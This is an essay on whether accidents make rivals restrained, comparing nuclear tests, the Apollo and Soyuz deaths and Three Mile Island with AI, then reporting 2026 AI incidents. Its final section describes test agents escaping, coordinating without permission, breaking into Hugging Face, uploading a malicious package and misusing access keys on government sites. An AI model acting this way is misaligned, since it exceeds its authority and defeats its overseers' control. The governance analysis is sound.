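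The first of those agreements set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent coded telegrams by Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and opened it in August. It cost very little and did not require either side to trust the other.

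The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. Each side could detect the banned tests from a distance. Aircraft and ground stations, for example, could pick up debris from an explosion in the air. An underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered two or three.

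The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the development of weapons. The United States held more tests a year in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before the 1958 moratorium, and nearly all the later tests were underground. America's military chiefs had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis contributed less to other safety measures. Kennedy had ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the crisis began.

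Relations between the two governments improved for a time, but they continued to compete in weapons. Estimates from the Federation of American Scientists, rounded to the nearest hundred, show that the Soviet Union started far behind the United States and caught up completely.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,300 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
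| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

Historians dispute claims that the crisis led to the test ban treaty and caused the build-up. The case for crediting it with the treaty is that Kennedy and Khrushchev both raised a test ban in the letters that ended the crisis, and their governments signed one nine months later. But the United States and Britain had offered a ban with the same basic terms in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The two sides also kept arguing over inspections for months after the crisis.

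Other things had also changed by the summer of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had learned so much from their 1961 and 1962 nuclear tests that they gave up less by stopping. Parents were worried about radioactive strontium in milk. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which was trying to build its own bomb. The Cuban missile crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to accept a test ban that was already available. Without the crisis, they might have taken longer to agree or failed to do so. The crisis is more clearly linked to the hotline because it exposed the communication problem that the hotline solved, although negotiators had discussed better communications before October 1962.

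The Soviet nuclear build-up had started before the Cuban missile crisis, although those who blame the crisis for it often cite Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, who told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet government approved one of its main new missiles, the R-36, in April 1962. It approved another, the UR-100, which it deployed in larger numbers, in March 1963, after the crisis. The estimated stockpile grew by about 850 warheads in the year before the crisis and about 920 in the year after. These estimates show no sudden change, but they are outside reconstructions and could easily miss one.

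The Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles may explain both the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet build-up that followed. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and the shortage remained after he had to remove them. The humiliation probably made it easier for Soviet commanders to get money for more missiles, but they would have wanted the missiles anyway.

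### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The United States and the Soviet Union each lost a crew in 1967 while racing to the Moon. On 27 January, the American astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in the first Apollo spacecraft due to carry a crew when a fire broke out. It used up the oxygen in the cabin in about 25 seconds, and all three died from breathing toxic gases.

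For the Apollo 1 launch rehearsal, NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and the cabin contained too much flammable material. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure from the fire held it shut, and even in good conditions it took at least 90 seconds to remove. Investigators thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire but never proved it. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, officials had classed the rehearsal as non-hazardous because there was no fuel in the rocket. The first firefighters arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm.

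The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) found that NASA's long record of success with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency". Yet NASA had commissioned research on oxygen fires, and its engineers had rejected a hatch that opened more quickly because it might open by accident in space.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no crews for 20 months, until October 1968. It had first expected to resume in March of that year, but the redesign was a much larger job than expected. Meanwhile, it launched the first Saturn V, the rocket built to reach the Moon, in November 1967 and tested the lunar lander in January 1968, both without crews. Before the fire, NASA had scheduled a possible Moon landing by the end of 1968. The landing came only about seven months after that, in July 1969, and some of the delay might have happened anyway because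 the lander was late.

The fire also forced NASA to spend more on safety. Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials to find replacements for flammable ones, according to Apollo Explorer's online copy of *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's official history. They designed a single hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and replaced the pure oxygen used on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. NASA put the direct cost of the accident at $410 million, mostly for changes to the spacecraft. The Senate committee reported that the estimated cost of the whole programme had risen by $472 million, largely because the launches would be spread over a longer period. Either sum is about 2% of Apollo's total cost of roughly $23 billion.

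NASA also gave safety staff more independence from the managers responsible for the schedule. It created new safety offices, and Congress told it to set up an outside advisory panel, which still exists. One NASA official proposed a new contract with the spacecraft's manufacturer that would reward quality more and punctuality less. The astronauts also gained influence. The Senate committee reported that no crew would fly until they were completely satisfied with the spacecraft.

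None of this ended the race. NASA's administrator, James Webb, said the deaths would not be "permitted to stop the program". The Senate committee put safety ahead of target dates but also called the target of landing by the end of 1969 essential to good management. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, disagreed in part, writing that missing the target for the sake of safety would be no disaster. They were also disturbed that, if nobody had died, Congress might never have learned about serious problems at the manufacturer that NASA had documented in 1965.

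Soviet officials learned of the fire at once, but it did not make them more cautious. On 9 March, General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, blamed it on American haste and said his own country was in no such hurry. But The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reports that all three uncrewed test flights of the new Soyuz spacecraft had failed. One craft could not orient itself for re-entry, another's rocket exploded on the launch pad, and the third came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the engineers still recommended going straight to a flight with a crew.

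The Soviet space program was under pressure to launch Soyuz 1 because no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten flights with its two-seat Gemini spacecraft. Soviet leaders also wanted a success around May Day. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* cautions that the records complicate the popular story that the Kremlin forced a launch on unwilling cosmonauts. The chief designer, Vasily Mishin, later complained that officials had always hurried his staff, but denied that this had led them to approve systems they did not trust.

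Soyuz 1 took off on 23 April 1967 with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov. The next day, its main parachute jammed in its container and the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute that had failed to separate. The capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour, killing Komarov. A second Soyuz had been due to launch with three more cosmonauts and dock with the first. The second part of The Space Review's *Fifty years later* concludes that their parachute would have jammed too.

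The Soviets may have learned so little from the Apollo fire because its technical lesson did not apply to them. Soyuz used ordinary air, so they could easily blame the fire on an American mistake. The more general lesson was not to launch a spacecraft before it was ready, but Kamanin treated that as a criticism of his rivals. A few Soviet officials opposed the launch of Soyuz 1, but a majority overruled them, and even the opponents had not suspected a problem with the parachutes.

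Cosmonauts did not fly again for 18 months. Engineers enlarged and reshaped the parachute container, and technicians began photographing each step of packing the parachutes. The Soviet Union also ran the uncrewed tests it had skipped, including the first automatic docking of two spacecraft, in October 1967. Soviet space budgets were secret, so there is no figure to compare with NASA's.

Nobody flew in orbit for more than 17 months. Each government paused because its spacecraft was unsafe to fly, without any agreement between them. Each also lost less by waiting because its rival was waiting too, as in the earlier example of two developers delaying their models. By late October 1968 both were flying crews again, and NASA's *50 Years Ago, Soviets Return Cosmonauts to Space* describes the race as apparently "back on".

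The deaths may have helped the two governments cooperate on one humanitarian matter. In December 1967, the United Nations General Assembly unanimously approved the Rescue Agreement, which requires countries to help astronauts in distress and return them home. Morozova (2022), in *On the 55th Anniversary of the Rescue Agreement*, traces the negotiations back to 1962, so the accidents did not start them. For years the two sides had disagreed about whether to return astronauts whose mission might not have been peaceful. Soviet commentary on the final talks cited the deaths of Komarov and the three Americans as a reason for urgency. But the agreement did not slow either country's space program, and it would not have helped in either accident, since all four men died in their own countries.

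### The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon

In December 1968, less than two years after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA took one of the biggest risks of the programme by sending three astronauts into orbit around the Moon on Apollo 8. They were the first crew to ride a Saturn V, which had suffered engine trouble and severe vibration on its previous flight. They also had no lander, so they depended on a single engine to bring them home from lunar orbit.

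People have long argued about whether NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. Frank Borman, who commanded the mission, wrote in 1988 that Deke Slayton, the head of the astronaut office, called him in in August 1968 and told him the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon before the end of the year. That October, the CIA claimed credit for the likely mission in an internal memo. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the CIA had been regularly briefing NASA's administrator, James Webb, on Soviet plans.

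The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* finds Borman's story weak because he took no part in the decision and wrote about it two decades later. Slayton's memoir gives the schedule as the reason and does not mention the Soviets. In April 1968, the CIA thought a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon was more likely in 1969 than in 1968. The uncrewed Soviet craft Zond 5 did fly around the Moon and return, but only in September, after NASA had mostly decided.

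The records of George Low, the NASA manager who proposed Apollo 8's flight to the Moon, suggest that the lunar lander's delay prompted the proposal. NASA had planned to test the lander in Earth orbit on that mission, but by August 1968 Low knew that it would not be ready until early 1969. Waiting would have put a landing by the end of the decade in doubt. Low suggested sending the command module to the Moon without the lander, which would also give NASA experience navigating and communicating at lunar distances before anyone tried to land. The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* traces the basic idea back to 1967, when planners were looking for ways to make up the time lost to the Apollo 1 fire.

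Soviet plans do not appear in any official NASA record of the decision or in Low's diary. Secret intelligence would not have appeared in unclassified papers, but Low could have referred to the Soviet flights that newspapers had covered. The schedule was probably the main reason for the decision, with Soviet activity adding some pressure before NASA gave final approval in November. But Kennedy had set the deadline behind that schedule to beat the Soviet Union, so NASA officials did not need a new CIA warning to feel competitive pressure.

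Apollo 8 also shows that an accident can have a narrow effect. The Apollo 1 fire made NASA far more careful about fires, wiring and hatches, but not about everything. The fire also put the programme behind schedule, which gave managers a reason to take a risk elsewhere.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

An accident can warn rivals only if they learn about it. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have revealed that it was breaking the treaty. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

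The accident did not slow the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded in the 1980s and moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but they learned about possible Soviet cheating rather than laboratory safety, so the secret increased distrust without making anyone more careful.

The Soviet Union also concealed a death that might have been a useful warning for Apollo. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. According to Oberg's *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (1988), no Soviet book or magazine had mentioned his existence before 1986. Soviet openness might not have saved the crew of Apollo 1, however, because NASA had not heeded the warnings it already had. Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, points out that NASA could have learned from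 at least seven oxygen fires at American test sites.

### When accidents led to restraint

The halts that followed these events had different causes, which largely explain how long they lasted.

| What stopped | For how long | Why it ended or lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, from 1958 | Almost 3 years | Soviet leaders saw more to gain by testing |
| The same countries' tests above ground, from 1963 | More than 60 years so far | Each side could detect violations and test underground instead |
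| American crewed spaceflight | 20 months after the fire | NASA finished its redesign |
| Soviet crewed spaceflight | 18 months | Engineers fixed the parachutes |

Accidents most reliably halted a programme when they left it with hardware it could not use. NASA could not launch astronauts in a spacecraft that might catch fire, and it needed neither an agreement with Moscow nor much general concern for safety to see that. Bravo had no such effect because the bomb worked, with a larger yield than its designers had predicted. AI accidents may often be more like Bravo. A model that breaks into another company's network may still write excellent software for paying customers, so its developer can keep selling it while looking for a fix.

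Who was hurt also mattered. The astronauts who died worked for NASA, and their colleagues could refuse to fly, whereas the people of Rongelap had no comparable power over the American weapons programme. A developer whose AI system harmed strangers would have less immediate reason to stop than one whose system wrecked its own research, unless courts or regulators penalised it.

When the hardware still worked, restraint lasted only where it was mutual and each side could check on the other. Those conditions were not quite enough, since both sides could also have detected atmospheric tests during the moratorium, but the Soviet Union openly resumed them. The 1963 treaty was binding, and it was also easier to obey because the laboratories could continue their work underground. An AI agreement that let developers keep improving their products in some way would probably be easier to sustain than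 a complete halt, though it would also slow them less.

Experts disagree about how well states could check on each other's AI work. AI Frontiers argues that a project to build superintelligence would need so many chips and so much electricity that intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look into both countries' military and commercial secrets. Each argument may be right about a different kind of limit. Satellites could reveal a giant data centre, much as aircraft could detect fallout, but they couldn't show whether it was training a more dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. A limit on data centre size would therefore be closer to the ban on atmospheric tests, while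 a promise to test every model thoroughly would be closer to the ban on underground tests that the two sides could not agree on in 1963.

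## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Three Mile Island happened to a company, unlike the accidents of the nuclear and space races, which happened to governments. Dozens of other companies responded by spending heavily on safety and inspecting one another's plants. People who expect an AI crisis to bring restraint often cite this response, but electricity companies in 1979 had much less to lose by being cautious than AI developers do.

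### What failed at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators at one of the Pennsylvania plant's two reactors stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and that none measured how much water covered the core. The operators thought the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose about one sixth that of a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

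In September 1977, the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to send out new instructions, but they never reached Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. It blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The operators' training had not prepared them for what happened, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected small faults that could combine to cause an accident. The commission wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

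The NRC issued no full-power licence for a new reactor until August 1980. It made utilities improve their valves, piping and automatic shutdown systems, retrain their operators and rehearse emergencies several times a year, and it placed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. The work went slowly, and in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that utilities had still not made, across at least 62 plants.

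### How the utilities policed one another

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body to set standards and inspect plants. They had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all, a lesson reflected in the title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Before the accident, officials recalled, each utility had behaved like an "independent barony".

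In the earlier example of two AI developers, each could adopt a measure that removed a 5% chance of an accident costing it $2 billion. Suppose an accident at either company would now cost both of them $2 billion, because the public would turn against the whole industry. Each would then gain $100 million, on average, when its rival adopted the measure, as well as when it adopted the measure itself. A developer that adopted the measure alone would still pay $330 million, so neither would go first. But each would pay up to $100 million to have its rival adopt it, which gives both a good reason to fund inspectors.

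A utility is in an easier position because no rival can take its customers while it waits. The measure costs it $60 million whatever other utilities do, and that is less than it gains from its own caution. It only needs to believe the danger is real to adopt the measure, and most utilities believed this after Three Mile Island.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest description of INPO's methods when it examined them in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one under inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two more on site and watched crews handle simulated emergencies. They avoided checklists so that managers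 would not treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read out all the grades to the 26 utility chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The other executives might then offer to lend staff to the plant. At the dinner for everyone attending, INPO announced only the plants that had received a 1.

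INPO needed several years to gain this authority, and it had help from the NRC. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns led the NRC to order the plant shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and by 1988 several top executives had lost their jobs. INPO normally kept its grades from outsiders, but it told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

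Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to cooperate. The Three Mile Island accident cost the plant's owner about $1 billion to clean up, more than three times its insurance cover. Utilities later founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer they own jointly. NEIL charges less to insure plants with good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and by 2011 none had tried.

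Before 1979, sharing the cost of accidents was not enough to make utilities police themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a 1975 law already required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere caused very large losses to the public. The utilities began policing themselves only after they had been through a disaster and begun paying premiums in advance. The required contribution may also have been too small to matter, since an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor.

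Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to hide one another's failings. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both began to emerge in court. According to Trout, the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

### Whether the plants became safer

American plants improved a great deal. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and a measure of collective radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Reactor output also rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000.

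The United States has not had another meltdown since Three Mile Island, which also suggests that its reactors became safer. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, puts the industry's experience before the accident at about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). American reactors have since run for more than 4,000. If meltdowns had continued at one every 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten more. A rate based on a single accident is very uncertain, but luck alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

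It is harder to say how much of this was INPO's doing. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

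Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that acid was corroding the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. By the time workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin liner to hold the pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

Safety measures also offset some of their own cost. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or less than $1 million per reactor. Developers would find it similarly easy to accept an AI safety measure that also made a product more reliable, but not one that held back a finished model for months of testing.

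### The decline that began before 1979

Orders for new American reactors fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. The essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* nevertheless treats the accident as the event that stopped American nuclear power from growing, and Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make the same argument.

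The fleet also kept growing after 1979. Utilities finished many of the reactors they were already building, and the number in operation rose from about 70 to more than 110 by 1990. The accident made those reactors slower and more expensive to complete. It probably helped to prevent a revival in orders, though it did not cause their collapse.

Hardly any utilities were trying to expand quickly when they founded INPO, which weakens the comparison with AI. Most of their nuclear investment was in reactors they already had or were finishing, and the best way to protect it was to avoid another accident. A frontier AI developer expects to earn much of its money from models it has not built yet, so it has far more to lose by slowing down.

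### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. The reactor exploded, and about 30 people died within months. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The government could not hide this accident as it had hidden the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

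In August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and international experts largely accepted their account. In 1992 the experts gave more weight to the reactor's design, in which inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. With either explanation, Western governments could argue that their own reactors were different, much as Soviet officials had dismissed the Apollo fire.

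Countries responded very differently.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 1986 | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | About 5% | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and had closed its last reactors by 1990 |
| Soviet Union | About 10% | Modified reactors of the same type, and restarted the other three at Chernobyl within 20 months |
| West Germany | About 30% | Finished reactors already under way but began no more; closed the last in 2023 |
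| France | About 70% | Continued to open new reactors until the end of the 1990s |

Italy could give up nuclear power easily because it had so little, and it then imported electricity from France. Germany took decades to close its last reactors, and did so only after another accident, at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Dependence does not explain everything, since the Soviet Union relied on nuclear power less than West Germany did and still kept it. But a country that has invested little in a technology can give it up more easily, so an AI crisis might lead to the strictest limits in countries that have no frontier developers.

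International cooperation went further after Chernobyl than after Three Mile Island. Within five months, governments had agreed on treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond. In 1989, plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which does similar work to INPO's around the world. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its members report on their own safety and review one another's reports, but it has no inspectors or penalties. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), prepared with INPO, is the latest American report.

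Operators in rival states could cooperate because they served different customers. An American utility lost nothing when a Soviet reactor became safer, and it gained some protection from the next public backlash. The treaties did not restrain nuclear weapons, where each side feared the other's progress.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Much of the research comparing the two industries is hopeful. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds optimism about borrowing from nuclear safety rules to regulate AI within a single country. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but explicitly excludes arms races from the comparison. That exclusion matters because AI and nuclear power differ most in how states compete over them.

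| Condition | Nuclear utilities after 1979 | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection from competitors | Mostly local monopolies, which could usually pass on approved costs | Little, since customers can switch quickly |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Partial |
| Pooled liability | Required by law, with a mutual insurer as well | None comparable |
| Regulator | Could shut any plant | No American agency has equivalent licensing powers |
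| Foreign rivals | Could not take a utility's customers | Could gain both customers and military advantage |
| Ease of inspection | Fixed sites and a few designs | Few companies, but fast-changing and secret technology |

Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation, so an "AI Three Mile Island" could turn the public against all of them, and one careless company could cause losses that fall mostly on its competitors. This is plausible if people blame the technology, but if they blame one company, its customers may switch to its rivals, which Three Mile Island's customers could not do.

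Developers may also feel less of the harm directly than nuclear operators do. Three Mile Island wrecked its owner's reactor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but placed much of the responsibility for reducing them on developers. Liability could make developers bear more of the harm, as it does in the race models. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer like NEIL. The requirement could also protect developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety.

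Trout says the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint safety body, has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. The oil industry's experience suggests that the Forum may not get there without outside pressure. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned that fears about antitrust law and trade secrets would make it difficult to create an INPO for oil, and both concerns also apply to AI. The commission also insisted that any such body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but in 2011 the industry set up its safety centre inside the institute.

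Nuclear power now offers a small test of how much competition matters. Several start-ups are hurrying to build new kinds of reactor, and a government pilot programme set them a target of 4 July 2026 for a sustained nuclear reaction. Camacho found in April that only one of the nine companies in the programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully and that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions. Those may be good reasons. But the start-ups depend on public trust just as the utilities do, and so far that has not persuaded most of them to join.

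An established safety system can survive competition. From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and safety at the affected nuclear plants seems to have held steady or improved. By then the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had built up its authority over nearly 20 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still close a plant. AI developers would have to build an equivalent system while already competing with each other.

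## What AI companies did after the incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to unilaterally stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The weaker replacement calls for a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, which is when it has least to lose by waiting. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

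Several accidents had happened since February. By the time that statement appeared, OpenAI had stopped parts of its training more than once. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model, without waiting for other developers to do the same.

### The incidents of July to September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that its staff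 discovered this only after the attack.

OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice the break-in, Yang (杨) reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools for detecting what a model meant to do but had not used them on this test because it had underestimated the system. NASA made a similar mistake in 1967, when officials classed the Apollo 1 rehearsal as non-hazardous.

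Other developers soon reported incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software written in the Python programming language. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins, and that Google's involved three companies.

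So many developers had incidents that it was hard to blame just one. If only OpenAI's agents had escaped, its customers could have moved to a rival with a clean record, and rivals would have had strong reason to continue development. Instead, the companies shared a reputation, somewhat like nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island.

Public alarm rose sharply in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that this was the week the debate about AI safety "broke into the public consciousness".

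Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the cases. In one, agents used developers' access keys to collect data from the Department of Education. In the other, agents took information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online. The harm was slight because all of the information was already public.

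### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September, three days after news of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

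Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The Soviet space programme did not treat the Apollo fire that way, and its officials blamed the fire on American haste.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm that they have done so, rather than a halt. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models, however, misbehave in ways worth studying. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on that work.

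His plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first of them alone.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | Only the company itself; Anthropic promised this at once |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies set common safety standards and limit how fast AI advances | Rival companies, and governments where the law stands in the way |
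| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The United States, China and others |

Anthropic's only unilateral promise in September was to let inspectors in, and it did not yet promise to slow down. Inspection still matters for the pace of development, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back together only if cheating would soon be discovered. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

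Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, is mostly about legislation. He wants a federal law that would make developers assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and provide for pacing more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than the federal law. Amodei also thinks companies that obey the law should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

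Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also defends Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to improve it, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a company known for good safety practices attracts better staff, and that its rivals copy the practices to compete. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that its lead makes other developers move faster. Mowshowitz thinks the benefits don't justify the added speed. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, and notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can still set an example from second place.

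### The question of China

China appears only briefly in the September plan, mainly in the third step. In November Amodei said more explicitly that he wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten chip controls.

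This answer depends on the size of the lead. If the United States is two years ahead, its companies could spend one of those years on safety and still come first. A lead of only a few months would not survive a slowdown of a year or two unless China also slowed down or the export controls did much to hold it back. Abiri's figures, from before the incidents, showed the gap between American and Chinese systems closing fast. But a six-week delay would leave the United States ahead in either case, so nothing Anthropic has actually done has yet put the lead over China at risk.

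In the plan, Amodei also asks American companies to restrain one another, while asking their government to make it harder for Chinese companies to compete. In Tan's model this could help, because a state that knows its rival is years behind has no need to hurry. But the Chinese government would have less reason to welcome a slowdown designed to keep China behind.

### How other leaders replied

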